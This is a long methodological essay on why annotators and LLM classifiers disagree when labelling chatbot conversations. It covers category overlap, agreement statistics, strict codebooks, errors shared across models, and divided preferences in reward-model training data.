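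The explanation is convincing, but reading those 400 conversations supports it less than it seems to, because the classifier had selected them. At a precision of 0.35, the researcher would have labelled roughly 260 of them Asking or Doing, and those would contain requests anyway. A fairer test would be to read conversations that a person had labelled Expressing and count how many also contain a request.

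Conversations that change category partway through probably contribute to the errors as well. The Nigerian user might tell the story in three messages and ask for help in a fourth. A majority vote would label the conversation Expressing, three to one, although someone who read it from start to finish would call it a request for advice. The classifier could then label every message correctly and still be counted as wrong about the conversation. The researcher could have measured how many errors came from the voting by also labelling each message.

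### Conversations without a task

Hicke and Tomlinson's measure of task completion is more clearly underspecified. They labelled 300 WildChat conversations themselves, 100 for each label that GPT-4o-mini had assigned ("not completed", "partially completed" and "completed"). They could skip conversations in other languages, which left 254 that both had labelled. They agreed on 62% of these, which gives a kappa of only 0.25.

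| | Annotator 2: not completed | Annotator 2: partially | Annotator 2: completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Annotator 1: not completed** | 15 | 7 | 51 |
| **Annotator 1: partially** | 1 | 12 | 30 |
| **Annotator 1: completed** | 1 | 7 | 130 |

The annotators disagreed about 97 conversations. In 51 of these, Annotator 1 chose "not completed" and Annotator 2 chose "completed", and the reverse happened only once. Careless labelling would not produce such a lopsided pattern. Most of the 51 had no concrete task. For example, the user types "Hi" and the chatbot asks what it can do. Annotator 1 may have chosen "not completed" because the chatbot had not accomplished anything, while Annotator 2 may have chosen "completed" because there was nothing left to do. Both readings fit the definitions, which assume that there is a task.

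A fourth label, "no task", would have improved agreement a great deal. If both annotators had used it for all 51 conversations and no others, agreement would have risen to 82% and kappa to about 0.70. The real gain would have been smaller, because not all of the 51 lacked a task. Hicke and Tomlinson could also have asked about completion only when there was a task to complete. Their separate prompt for intent already had a category for users who just want to chat or play.

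No such rule would resolve the 30 conversations that Annotator 1 called partially completed and Annotator 2 called completed. There is no sharp line between a partial answer and a complete one, and Annotator 2 was more generous, labelling 83% of conversations "completed" compared with Annotator 1's 54%. A scale, or a list of what a complete answer must contain, would work better for these cases.

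The choice of sample also affects which annotator the LLM classifier appears to match more closely. On the 300 conversations, it agreed with Annotator 1 more often (52%) than with Annotator 2 (39%), largely because, like Annotator 1, it labelled many of the cases without a task "not completed". But the classifier labels most of WildChat "completed", and Annotator 2 nearly always agreed with that label. When Hicke and Tomlinson reweighted the sample to match the full corpus, estimated agreement was 72% with Annotator 1 and 81% with Annotator 2.

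Hicke and Tomlinson concluded that their classifier was largely detecting whether the user had a concrete task. This affects how to interpret one of their main results, that people who use Bing Copilot on more days complete more of their tasks. Frequent users may get better results from the chatbot, or they may just be less likely to send only a greeting.

### Neighbouring categories in companion chats

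In *When Chatbots Accommodate*, Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how chatbots respond to users who reveal distress, ask for help with a personal problem or voice strong beliefs. They used about 47,000 turns of conversation with GPT-4.1 and with Replika and Character.AI, which people use for companionship. They sorted the chatbots' replies into seven categories, including advice, follow-up questions, emotional validation, agreement with a belief, and a single category for pushback, boundaries and referrals to outside help.

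To prepare the categories, two of the researchers labelled ten batches of 100 turns, and after each batch the team compared labels and merged or split categories. The same two people then independently labelled 300 exchanges (600 turns), giving each turn a primary label and, if they wished, a secondary one. Kappa was 0.66 for the primary labels alone and 0.81 under a lenient rule that also accepted matches with secondary labels.

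The difference suggests that many disagreements were about which of two suitable labels should come first, but some of it may be an artefact of chance matches. If seven categories are equally common, two random single labels match 14% of the time. If both annotators always added a second label and any match counted, random labels would match 52% of the time. The real effect must be smaller because the secondary labels were optional. Even so, a lenient kappa is comparable with a strict one only if its correction for chance accounts for the extra opportunities to match.

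Under the codebook's rule for overlap, advice and follow-up questions are labelled as such even if sympathy comes first, and "emotional validation" is only for replies that just affirm the user's feelings. Even so, the two researchers used that label very differently. Going by the published precision and recall, the LLM classifier (Gemini 3 Flash) chose it about 50% more often than one researcher and about 30% less often than the other, so one researcher must have used it roughly twice as often as the other.

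The priority rule settles which label to use when a reply contains both validation and pushback, but annotators still have to decide whether a sympathetic reply contains any pushback. Subtle pushback counts under the codebook. One of its examples is "It sounds like you are carrying the guilt for a mistake they made," which hints that the user shouldn't feel guilty. An example of pure validation is a remark that the user's situation sounds exhausting. There is no sharp line between such a hint and ordinary comfort.

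Gemini mostly missed these hints. When it labelled a reply as pushback or referral, it was usually right (precision 0.85 and 0.92 against the two researchers), but its recall was only 0.29 and 0.34, so it used the label about a third as often as they did. Chu and colleagues report that Gemini tended to label both pushback and agreement with beliefs as validation. These errors affect the subject of the study, whether companions challenge vulnerable users or go along with them, and the researchers treat their pushback figures as lower bounds.

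Blurred categories also make results depend on the labelling model. When Claude Opus 4.8 relabelled a fifth of the conversations with identical instructions, 13.5% of its labels for users' messages and 24.4% of those for chatbots' replies differed from Gemini's. Giving Claude 16 earlier turns instead of four changed only about 5% and 10% of its labels, respectively. The main results held under both models, but a single percentage, such as the share of replies that offer validation, would be less reliable.

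### Whether fewer categories help

Merging categories may not improve agreement, though it is a common response to low agreement and assumes that coarse distinctions are easier than fine ones. In *How You Ask Shapes What You Get* (Baek, Lee and Shin, 2026), an LLM classifier sorted 16,447 opening messages asking a chatbot for advice into 25 topics, which form seven groups. Two annotators then labelled 100 of the messages without seeing the classifier's choices. Their kappa was 0.70 for the 25 topics and 0.72 for the seven groups, a difference well within sampling error.

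Merging achieved so little because the annotators had chosen topics from different groups in 24 of the 27 disagreements. They chose the same topic for 73 messages and the same group for 76. Since each topic belongs to one group, merging resolved only three disagreements.

Much of this seems to come from overlap built into the seven groups. One group is "Personal Decisions & Recommendations", and every message was in the sample because it asked for help with a decision. A request for films like *Star Wars* would fit either that group or "Creative & Media". One annotator put 12 messages in the decisions group and 27 in "Creative & Media", while the other put 23 and 19. Measured against the annotators' labels, the classifier did best on relationships and technical subjects. It did badly on "Other", where the annotators' own counts were 15 and 9.

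Merging categories removes only the disagreements between them, so it helped in one study of AI agents but not in another. For *DelegationBench* (2026), three annotators labelled 156 scenarios as "act", "ask", "request" or "refuse". Reducing these to "act" and "don't act" removed between a quarter and two fifths of the disagreements, depending on the pair of annotators, and raised Krippendorff's alpha from 0.44 to 0.54. In *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026), two annotators sorted 100 cases into "not a request", "required only" and "discretionary". Merging the first two left agreement at 90%, so all ten disagreements must have involved "discretionary". Kappa fell from 0.84 to 0.80 because annotators agree more often by chance when there are only two categories.

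Even two categories can be hard to tell apart. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) had three annotators decide whether each of 100 messages was collaborative or directive. Fleiss' kappa was 0.51, which means that two annotators agreed on about three quarters of the messages if both labels were equally common. Merging the two categories would have removed the distinction altogether. Similarly, if Chu and colleagues had merged pushback with validation, agreement would have improved, but the study could no longer have shown whether the chatbots pushed back.

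Asking annotators how confident they are may be more useful than merging categories. In Baek and colleagues' check, one annotator agreed with the classifier on 89% of the messages they felt sure about, 66% of those in the middle and 41% of the doubtful ones. The three groups were similar in size. An analyst could report results with and without the doubtful messages. However, confidence ratings are hard to compare between people. One annotator for *DelegationBench* gave the highest confidence rating to 155 of 156 scenarios.

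Defining the categories statistically doesn't produce sharp boundaries either. Baek and colleagues also used a statistical procedure to group the messages by how users phrased them, and found six styles. When they repeated the procedure on resampled data, the average agreement between groupings was 0.55, where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means agreement no better than chance. An earlier version of the analysis had scored 0.78, but only because one feature had been entered twice, which made the groups look more distinct than they were. The researchers now describe the styles as dense regions in a continuous space rather than as distinct types.

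Their main finding doesn't depend on the boundaries between styles. One style consists of long messages that contain little information about what the user wants. Chatbots gave a direct answer to 19% of these, compared with 67% for an average style, and asked for clarification hardly more often. A simple score for how specific a message is identifies these messages fairly well. Given one message from this style and one from another, the score ranks them correctly 91% of the time. Using a score for a vague distinction like this one avoids having to decide exactly which messages count as uninformative.

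### One label or several

Forced choice means asking an annotator for exactly one label. This is convenient because the shares add up to 100%, so they fit in a pie chart and are easy to compare between months or countries. When categories overlap, however, the shares depend on the rule for breaking ties. Suppose that out of 1,000 messages, 60 are only about health, 180 only ask for specific facts, and 40 do both. With a single label, health makes up between 6% and 10% of messages, depending on how the 40 are labelled. If annotators can assign both labels, they don't need a tie-breaking rule, and the shares are 10% for health and 22% for specific facts.

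A multi-label scheme also preserves combinations of categories. An analyst can count the 40 health questions that ask for a fact, which might matter to someone studying whether people check their prescriptions with a chatbot. However, the shares no longer add up to 100%, which may mislead readers who sum them. Annotators also differ in how many labels they assign. An annotator who leaves out "health" may have rejected the label or may have stopped after finding another that fit. Asking a separate yes-or-no question for every category avoids this uncertainty, but OpenAI's 24 topics would then require 24 decisions per message.

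Giving each conversation a primary label and an optional secondary one, as Chu and colleagues did, is a reasonable compromise. The primary labels still add up to 100%, and the secondary ones show which categories overlap. Dividing a conversation equally between its labels, as Roy Chowdhury and Garimella did with ties, also keeps the total at 100%, but it is hard to interpret a count in which half a conversation is about health.

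An annotator who gives a message several labels may mean that all of them apply or that any one of them could be right, and the instructions have to make clear which. For the question about alcohol and azithromycin, an annotator who chooses "health" and "specific information" means that both are true. For "I've been dreading work lately", an annotator who chooses "distressed" and "not distressed" can only mean that either would be defensible. A list of every label that could reasonably apply is called a response set. Unlike ordinary multi-label annotation, which records content, it records doubt about which label is right. If annotators mix the two methods, nobody can tell from the data whether a message had two topics or one uncertain topic.

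For Asking, Doing and Expressing, the overlap would mostly disappear if annotators answered two questions instead of choosing one category.

| | Requests something | Requests nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **Shares something personal** | The story about the silent seller, with a plea for advice | "I'm so happy about my promotion!" |
| **Shares nothing personal** | "What's the capital of Peru?" | "Hola" |

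The top left cell would contain the conversations that the four-country study found so hard to place. Greetings would go in the bottom right, so they wouldn't be counted among people who confide in ChatGPT. Requests could then be divided into Asking and Doing. The questions are still somewhat vague, since "I have a headache" may or may not be a request for help, and it isn't always clear what counts as "personal". They also work best for single messages. For a whole conversation, an annotator would have to decide whether the user did each thing at any point, and longer conversations would be more likely to get a "yes" to both.

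## Whether stricter definitions make labels correct or only consistent

Clearer questions and extra categories usually raise agreement, but they can also change what the labels measure. Agreement coefficients measure only reliability, which is how consistent the labels are. Labels also need validity, which means they capture what they are supposed to measure.

The consistency and correctness of labels can change independently. Suppose a codebook asks annotators to mark messages from distressed users, and they often disagree. A stricter version tells them to mark every message containing "cried", "sad" or "hopeless", and no others. Annotators now agree almost perfectly, but they mark "I laughed until I cried" and miss "I haven't slept since the funeral".

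Renaming a category can also change its validity, even if the same messages stay in it. OpenAI's leftover category, Expressing, is a poor count of people sharing their feelings but may be a good count of messages that request nothing, so renaming it "No request" would make it more valid.

Low reliability limits how accurate labels can be. If every item has one correct label, two annotators who disagree about an item can't both be right. Two annotators who disagree on 29 items out of 100 therefore average at most 85.5 correct labels each. High reliability doesn't guarantee accuracy, because annotators can make the same mistakes.

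### The case for a strict codebook

The usual argument for strict codebooks is that annotators disagree because definitions are loose, so tighter definitions, which leave less to personal judgement, will increase agreement and improve the labels. The step from more agreement to better labels depends on the unstated assumption that labels are more often correct when annotators agree on them.

Berlin and Swanda (2026), who work on detecting harmful content at the technology company Cisco, make a version of this argument in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*. They conclude that a short definition is incomplete if two language models from different companies read it and disagree about a conversation.

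Some disagreement between annotators has causes that no definition would fix. O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues searched WildChat for programmers who expected a chatbot to do something it couldn't, such as open a web page (*User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, 2025). In an early round with 29 conversations and 11 categories, Fleiss' kappa was 0.52. Some annotators had overlooked a single telling sentence in a long transcript. They also disagreed about users who asked whether a program "works". Such a user may believe that the chatbot can run the program, or may just want an opinion on the code, and the conversation often doesn't show which.

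### Lapses of attention and boundary disputes

O'Brien and colleagues then kept only eight categories for which they had found clear examples. Three annotators independently labelled 30 new conversations, and kappa was 0.62. When they compared notes, they found that two disagreements arose because someone had missed a phrase. Others came from a dispute about the "Algebra" category, which one annotator had used for requests to supply an equation and the other two had reserved for requests to solve one. The group decided that requests to supply an equation don't count as "Algebra" and added this to the codebook. Kappa rose to 0.72, with a 95% interval from 0.56 to 0.83.

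Once someone points out a lapse, everyone accepts the correction. A second reading is the best remedy for lapses, and a longer codebook may cause more of them by giving annotators more to remember. Rereading doesn't settle a boundary dispute, so the group has to make a ruling. But the opposite ruling on equations would have raised kappa about as much, so the increase isn't evidence that the group chose the better rule.

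The kappa of 0.72 also comes from the same 30 conversations that prompted the new rule, after the annotators had discussed them. New conversations would raise boundary questions that nobody had yet settled, so agreement on them could well be lower. The improvement was small in absolute terms, too. Each pair of annotators disagreed on 11 to 15 of 240 decisions (30 conversations times eight categories), compared with about 18 before, as estimated from the earlier kappa.

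A fairer test uses new items, as Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues (2026) did in *Agreement Is Not Validity* with transcripts of online maths tutoring. Annotators had to decide why a pupil had answered wrongly, for example because of a conceptual gap or an arithmetic slip. The researchers revised the codebook about ten times and tried each revision on new items. Two of the researchers, who had already labelled more than 500 examples between them, then applied the final version to 100 new items. They still disagreed on 29, and kappa was 0.59. Agreement on ordinary cases would probably be higher, because the sample deliberately included many cases from categories that were hard to tell apart. Some of the disagreement may also have been unavoidable, because the transcripts left out the pupil's written work and what was on the screen.

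O'Brien and colleagues made their labels more reliable partly by measuring something narrower than users' beliefs, which they could not observe. They labelled messages that presupposed an ability the chatbot lacked. But someone who pastes a link may expect the chatbot to open it or may be testing whether it can. The researchers acknowledge this and call the misconceptions "potential", but a headline about their results could easily omit that word.

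### Applying a rule or reporting a judgement

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) shows experimentally that detailed definitions can remove a great deal of disagreement. The researchers randomly divided 60 crowdworkers in the UK into three groups of 20, and everyone labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The researchers had picked posts on which earlier annotators disagreed.

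| Question and instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Do you personally feel this post is hateful? | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Does it meet the criteria for hate speech? (short definition) | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Does it meet the criteria for hate speech? (detailed guidelines) | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The short definition described hate speech as abuse that targets a protected group or its members. It didn't help at all, probably because annotators still had to decide for themselves what was abusive. Making a definition slightly stricter may therefore not help.

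Röttger and colleagues distinguish descriptive annotation, which asks annotators to report their own judgement, from prescriptive annotation, which asks them to apply someone else's rule. Prescriptive annotation suits a company that has to enforce a content policy, or an analyst who wants topic counts to be comparable from month to month. Descriptive annotation suits questions about people's reactions, such as whether users in different countries find a chatbot's replies condescending. In a prescriptive project, low agreement means the guidelines or the training need work. In a descriptive project, the disagreement may itself be a finding, so rules should not remove it.

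Descriptive annotation may need dozens or hundreds of annotators per item to represent a population. Prescriptive annotation requires someone to choose which belief goes into the guidelines, though readers can then inspect and dispute that choice. Röttger and colleagues are most critical of datasets that fall in between, where annotators fill the gaps in a loose definition with their own views. The resulting labels are neither a proper survey of opinion nor a consistent application of one rule.

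The kappa of 0.78 shows that people can follow the detailed guidelines. It isn't evidence that the guidelines define hate speech well, since guidelines with different rulings might have produced the same agreement.

Strict codebooks often replace an overall judgement with a checklist, and the two can give different results. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) compared them using four invented rules, which covered school meals, dogs in apartment buildings, clothing and online comments. Some participants only noted which of three features an item had, such as high sugar content, and the researchers counted any one of them as a violation. Others saw the rule and judged whether the item broke it. Each rule had 2,000 items, and each item received 20 labels of each kind. The checklist gave a violation rate 15 to 20 percentage points higher for meals and dogs,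 and less than eight points higher for clothing and online comments. The difference remained when the people noting features were told the context. A codebook that breaks "harmful" or "unhelpful" into visible features may therefore give a different percentage of harmful or unhelpful conversations from one that asks annotators for the judgement directly.

### Definitions hundreds of lines long

Berlin and Swanda took prescriptive annotation much further. They wrote a separate document for each category of harm, with required elements, exclusions, worked examples and rulings on difficult cases. The one for harassment has more than 300 lines. Four people and three models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1) used the full documents to label the same 392 conversations from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests for testing chatbots. The researchers then compared two groups, three of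 the people and the three models, by how often each group was not unanimous on whether someone was trying to cause or obtain harm.

| Category | Three people not unanimous | Three models not unanimous |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| Non-violent crime | 30.1% | 8.4% |
| Hate speech | 2.3% | 1.4% |

Berlin and Swanda think the models agreed more than people did because people can't keep such long documents in mind and fall back on intuition. A model rereads the whole document for every conversation and judges one category at a time. The researchers examined the 91 cases in which most of the people disagreed with most of the models, and found that the human annotators repeatedly made two errors. The annotators treated the categories as mutually exclusive, so a conversation filed under financial harm did not also count as non-violent crime. They also flagged alarming words without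 checking the required elements, for example when a death threat had no identifiable target.

Most of the gap may come from one rule in the document, which lists piracy as a non-violent crime. Three of the four annotators did not apply it to a question about downloading a copyrighted film for free. Berlin and Swanda mention 100 similar cases, and the three-person panel was split on about 118 conversations in this category. If the fourth annotator, who did flag piracy, was on the panel, those cases could account for most of the splits, and a short reminder might have prevented them. In the other two categories, the models' advantage is about two and four conversations.

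By the written rule, the three annotators were wrong about piracy. But if a company used labels that followed the rule to announce how many people ask chatbots for help with crime, readers who share the annotators' intuition would imagine something more serious than pirating a film. The labels would be consistent and fit the definition but still be misleading for that claim.

Berlin and Swanda don't always treat the document as the standard. Their first harassment definition missed 65% of the conversations that annotators had labelled harassment. It excluded political criticism of public figures, and 17 of the 26 missed conversations were requests to invent defamatory stories about named politicians. All four annotators had labelled 23 of the 26 as harassment. Later revisions reduced the share missed to 48%. Models could have applied the first version with perfect consistency, so we can't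 tell from agreement alone whether the annotators or the document need correcting.

The researchers also compared the long documents with one-paragraph definitions on WildChat. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 disagreed about harassing content in 47 of every 1,000 conversations with the paragraph and in 1.5 with the full document. Some of this drop may come from the models flagging fewer conversations, because under the full document a model should flag a conversation only when every required element is clearly present. Two models that each flag one conversation in 1,000 can disagree on at most two, even if they never flag the same one.

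The long documents still left 191 disagreements among the three leading models. In a sample the researchers read, most were ambiguous, and the models had relied on different passages of the same document. One user asked, "how do people smoke meth?" Opus treated this as a request for information and GPT-5.4 as a request for help with drug use. More rules settle known cases, but they add phrases that need interpreting, such as "plausible lawful purpose".

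### When models share a misreading

Models that agree may be making the same mistake. O'Brien and colleagues noticed that their LLM classifier was interpreting the rule on internet access too literally, and did not apply the label if a user supplied a link without explicitly telling the chatbot to open it. After they reworded the instructions, the classifier added the label in 105 cases and removed it in 14. The final count for this misconception was 221 conversations, so the literal interpretation would have lowered it substantially. Several models could easily have interpreted the rule the same way.

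*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. The random baseline is rather low, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, to people as well as models. But shared errors weaken agreement as evidence of correctness, whatever their cause.

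Cohn and colleagues found the same problem in labelling. They gave their codebook and 17 worked examples to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Any two models agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.76 to 0.78, but with the human reference labels at only 0.52 to 0.60. A majority vote of the three did no better, at 0.57. All three models overused the label "conceptual gap". In one case, the recording cut off before the pupil finished answering, so the annotators had made no diagnosis, but every model chose "conceptual gap". The reference labels are themselves uncertain, since they came from the same two people who had first disagreed on 29 items, but a diagnosis based on an answer that was cut off is hard to defend.

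Models don't always agree closely with each other. In *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation* (2026), seven models agreed with each other less than human annotators did on all six features the study measured.

Models may also agree because they attach the same familiar meaning to a category's name, however the codebook defines it. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, tested this by swapping definitions between labels, as if "rally" were given the definition of a march. On reports of US protests, the small model Mistral-7B followed the swapped definitions 11% of the time and kept the original meanings 56% of the time. Further training on human labels made it more accurate under the normal codebook, but also more likely to keep the original meanings after a swap. These are small, older models, and even a person might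 assume such a swap was a printing error. The large effect of Berlin and Swanda's documents suggests that leading models use detailed definitions, at least when these don't contradict the label's ordinary meaning.

Disagreement between models is more informative than agreement, because it can show experts where they need to clarify a codebook. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), six models labelled 6,595 utterances from tutoring sessions using an early codebook. Experts then labelled some of the most disputed cases and gave their reasons, which an LLM used to rewrite the codebook. Models using the new version matched the experts' labels 65% of the time, compared with 58% for a codebook that the experts had revised over six months. Two automatic methods without expert labels did worse than the unrevised codebook. Models can help find an unclear boundary,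 but they can't determine which side the experts would choose. The method also misses cases that all six models get wrong in the same way, because the experts see only disputed cases.

### Agreement on a summary

In *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions*, agreement rose when the models were given less of each conversation. Claude Opus 4.6 labelled 100,000 WildChat conversations and found a failure in 62,557 of them. It classed 79% of these failures as invisible, meaning something went wrong but the user didn't react.

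To check the method, the researchers compared Opus with GPT-5.4 on 10,000 conversations. When both models read the transcripts, kappa for the type of failure was 0.62. In a two-stage version, three models first tagged each conversation for 63 signals, such as a factual error or a frustrated user. Opus and GPT-5.4 then each chose the final label from a short report of those tags, without seeing the conversation, and kappa rose to 0.84. When the two models received both the report and the transcript, kappa was 0.77.

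Two models labelling a transcript can disagree about what happened and about which label fits. If both work only from the same report of the transcript, they share one account of what happened and can differ only on the label. If that report lists no problem with the reply about azithromycin killing germs, both models will probably record a success, and neither can detect what the reply left out.

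The study's detailed figures support this explanation. A "confidence trap" is a failure in which the chatbot gives a wrong answer with certainty and the user accepts it. Kappa for this label was 0.51 with transcripts and 0.92 with reports. Yet in the first stage, kappa was only 0.49 for the signal "factual error" and 0.46 for "false confidence". The models still disagreed about whether replies were wrong, but the figure of 0.84 leaves out that stage.

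The researchers argue that consistent labels matter more to them than any single conversation because they want to study broad patterns. They also say that many transcripts are too technical for people to check without AI, and that the labelling models are far more capable than the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models that wrote the replies. That is a good reason to trust the labels on errors in facts or code, but a weaker one to trust them on whether users got what they wanted, which the log often doesn't show. Random errors partly cancel out across many conversations, but a shared tendency to label too many failures would distort the broad patterns. The published figures measure only how often the models agree with each other, so they can't be used to detect a bias the models share.

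The figure of 79% also depends heavily on conversation length. In 63% of the conversations, the user wrote only one message, so almost any failure counts as invisible because the user had no later message in which to complain. The most common type, the "walkaway", is a conversation that ends unresolved without any sign of dissatisfaction, but a satisfied user who closes the page leaves the same log. Among longer conversations, the invisible share is 50%. Together, the 79% and 50% figures imply that nearly three quarters of the invisible failures were in single-message conversations. The researchers found a lower failure rate in a separate sample of single-message conversations, which would put that proportion closer to half.

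If half of the invisible failures were not failures, the overall failure rate would fall from 63% to 38%, but 65% of the remaining failures would still be invisible. In longer conversations, the invisible share of failures would fall from 50% to 33%. The claim that users complain about only a minority of failures is therefore fairly robust for WildChat as a whole. The failure rate is much less certain, and so is the claim that users stay silent about half of the failures when they keep writing.

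## Why careful annotators disagree

Suppose two annotators disagree about whether the reply on azithromycin in the fever conversation was helpful. One of them may have misread it. They may have imagined different patients. One may have taken "helpful" to mean pleasing to the user, and the other to mean medically sound. Or they may agree on all of that and want different things from a chatbot, such as a short answer or a thorough one. Each cause should be handled differently.

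*Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, divides the causes into data, task and annotator factors. Data factors include ambiguous wording and missing context. Task factors include unclear instructions, very fine scales and fatigue. Annotator factors include mistakes and lasting differences between people, such as moral values. The survey also separates random variation from systematic variation, which a model could learn to predict. Random variation includes slips, and systematic variation includes an annotator's consistent preference for short replies.

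| Cause | Factor | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Annotator, mostly random | The same person relabels the item after a delay | The person changes the label and calls the old one a mistake |
| Ambiguity in the item | Data | Add context, such as earlier messages | Labels converge |
| Ambiguity in the task | Task | Revise the instructions and label new items | Labels converge, and annotators say they had read the old instructions differently |
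| Taste, values or experience | Annotator, systematic | Compare groups, and compare individuals over many items | The same people keep differing in the same direction |

Having annotators relabel the same items gives a baseline for judging disagreement between them, but few projects collect it. Xu and Jurgens cite a study in which annotators contradicted their own earlier labels about 25% of the time across four language tasks. If two annotators disagree with each other on 25% of items, and each disagrees with their own earlier labels just as often, a difference in taste isn't needed to explain their disagreement. An annotator may also call a borderline case "distressed" on Monday and "not distressed" on Friday without making a mistake, so it helps to ask which label they stand by.

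The other tests can mislead too. A strict new rule can raise agreement even when annotators had understood the old instructions in the same way and disagreed because of their values. Comparing groups can miss differences of taste unrelated to the groups. For example, age may not predict who likes bullet points. Causes also combine. How ambiguous "jump down MRT track" is depends partly on whether the annotator knows Singlish.

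### Preferences between two replies

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for causes of disagreement in two datasets that developers use to train chatbots. Both contain pairs of replies to the same prompt.

- MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs. Four annotators compared each pair and chose the better reply or a tie. They also said whether their preference was slight or significant.
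- HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, with three to five annotators for each. They scored each reply separately for helpfulness, from 1 to 5. The researchers counted a difference of one point as a slight preference and a larger one as significant.

A pair of replies counted as diverging if annotators preferred different ones, unless all their preferences were slight or ties. By this rule, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged. Annotators had significant preferences in both directions on only 11% of pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2. Agreement, measured by weighted kappa with squared distances, was 0.268 in MultiPref and 0.389 in HelpSteer2.

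The rates of 39% and 24% are hard to compare because annotators are more likely to diverge on a pair when more of them label it. Suppose there are no ties and each annotator has a 10% chance of choosing the less popular reply. Three annotators will then diverge on 27% of pairs and four on 34%. These figures are the same whether annotators choose that reply because of unusual tastes or by clicking the wrong button, so we can't infer the cause from a high rate of divergence alone.

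The researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes of disagreement. Three of the researchers then independently labelled another 50 pairs from each dataset to see whether they agreed on the causes.

| Cause | What the annotators disagreed about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified prompt | Which valid reading of the request to follow | 20% | 22% |
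| Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Paragraphs, lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | The style of creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How much knowledge to assume | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Refusing because a request seems unsafe | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Refusing because the model can't do the task | 4% | 4% |
| Comply or refuse | Whether to answer at all | 5% | 4% |
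| Refuse or refuse | Which of two refusals is better | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Whether a reply is wrong, and how much that matters | 14% | 24% |

The columns add up to about 160% because annotators could disagree about a pair for several reasons. One prompt was whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the replies ran to 356 and 53 words. Another was an instruction to pretend to be a database server. In one reply the chatbot described itself as a server, while in the other it displayed a command prompt and waited. MultiPref probably has more disputes about refusals because some of its prompts come from a collection designed to provoke harmful replies.

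Zhang and colleagues conclude that over 75% of disagreements involve factors such as verbosity, complexity or underspecified prompts, and that most come from individual preferences rather than annotators' errors. Their list of factors is a convincing account of what people can reasonably disagree about, but it is weaker evidence that annotators rarely make mistakes, because it has no category for them. Its "Errors" category covers only mistakes in the chatbot's replies. The researchers also inferred the causes from the replies without asking the annotators. Two replies to the same prompt usually differ in length, so verbosity can nearly always be given as an explanation. A fairer test would be to count how often the same differences occur in pairs on which everyone agreed. If 38% of those pairs also differed noticeably in length, verbosity would explain little of the disagreement.

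The causes of disagreement were moderately hard to label. Krippendorff's alpha among the three researchers was 0.68 for MultiPref and 0.62 for HelpSteer2, with partial credit for overlapping sets of causes.

### What models learn from divided preferences

Developers use preference labels to train a reward model, which gives each reply a score, and then train the chatbot to produce replies with high scores. The standard version, called Bradley-Terry, turns the scores of replies A and B into a probability:

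P(A is preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(score of B − score of A))

A preference model predicts which of two chatbot replies people will prefer. Developers usually train it on the majority label, which makes a three-to-one split look the same as a unanimous vote. Training it on every annotator's label preserves the split, but a predicted probability of 0.5 could still mean either that everyone finds the replies about equally good or that half of the annotators strongly prefer one reply and half strongly prefer the other.

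Zhang and colleagues trained several reward models and compared their scores for 500 new pairs of replies from each dataset. For HelpSteer2, a model trained to predict the combined helpfulness scores gave the two replies scores that differed by 1.57 points on average when annotators agreed on a winner, and by 0.86 when most called it a tie. The average gap on diverging pairs was 1.22, about halfway between the other two, and it rose to 1.34 for pairs with significant preferences on both sides. Among diverging pairs, the model therefore separated the replies more when annotators were more sharply divided.

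LLM judges showed a similar pattern. On MultiPref, a judge using a standard prompt from Chatbot Arena picked a winner for 73.1% of the pairs where annotators agreed on the better response, 73.8% of those where they diverged, and only 42.6% of those where they agreed on a tie. The pattern was less clear on HelpSteer2, where the corresponding figures were 64.6%, 57.3% and 51.9%.

Zhang and colleagues think an ideal judge would call divided pairs ties, which seems too strong. If three out of four people prefer a reply, a judge that picks it has correctly predicted what most people want, and that may be all a developer needs. Their objection is stronger when a judge consistently favours one side of a policy dispute. When annotators were divided between a reply that complied with a request and one that refused, one judge chose the compliant reply 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. Among refusals,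 it favoured those that encouraged the user to seek professional help and marked down those that plainly said the model could not comply. Another judge gave an average of 8.5 out of 10 to replies that covered several readings of a vague prompt and 6.9 to replies that asked what the user meant, so a chatbot designed to ask before guessing will score lower.

The researchers instead predict a distribution of rewards for each reply, with a mean and a standard deviation. The difference between two rewards then also has a distribution, which they divide into labels. A difference within half a point is a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 is a slight preference, and anything larger is a significant preference. The model learns to match the share of annotators who chose each label.

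In an invented example, two replies have independent rewards, both with a mean of 3. If both standard deviations are 0.2, the model predicts that 92% of annotators will call a tie. If both are 1, it predicts that only 28% will call a tie and 29% will have a significant preference for one reply. A reward model with a single score per reply would make the same prediction in both cases.

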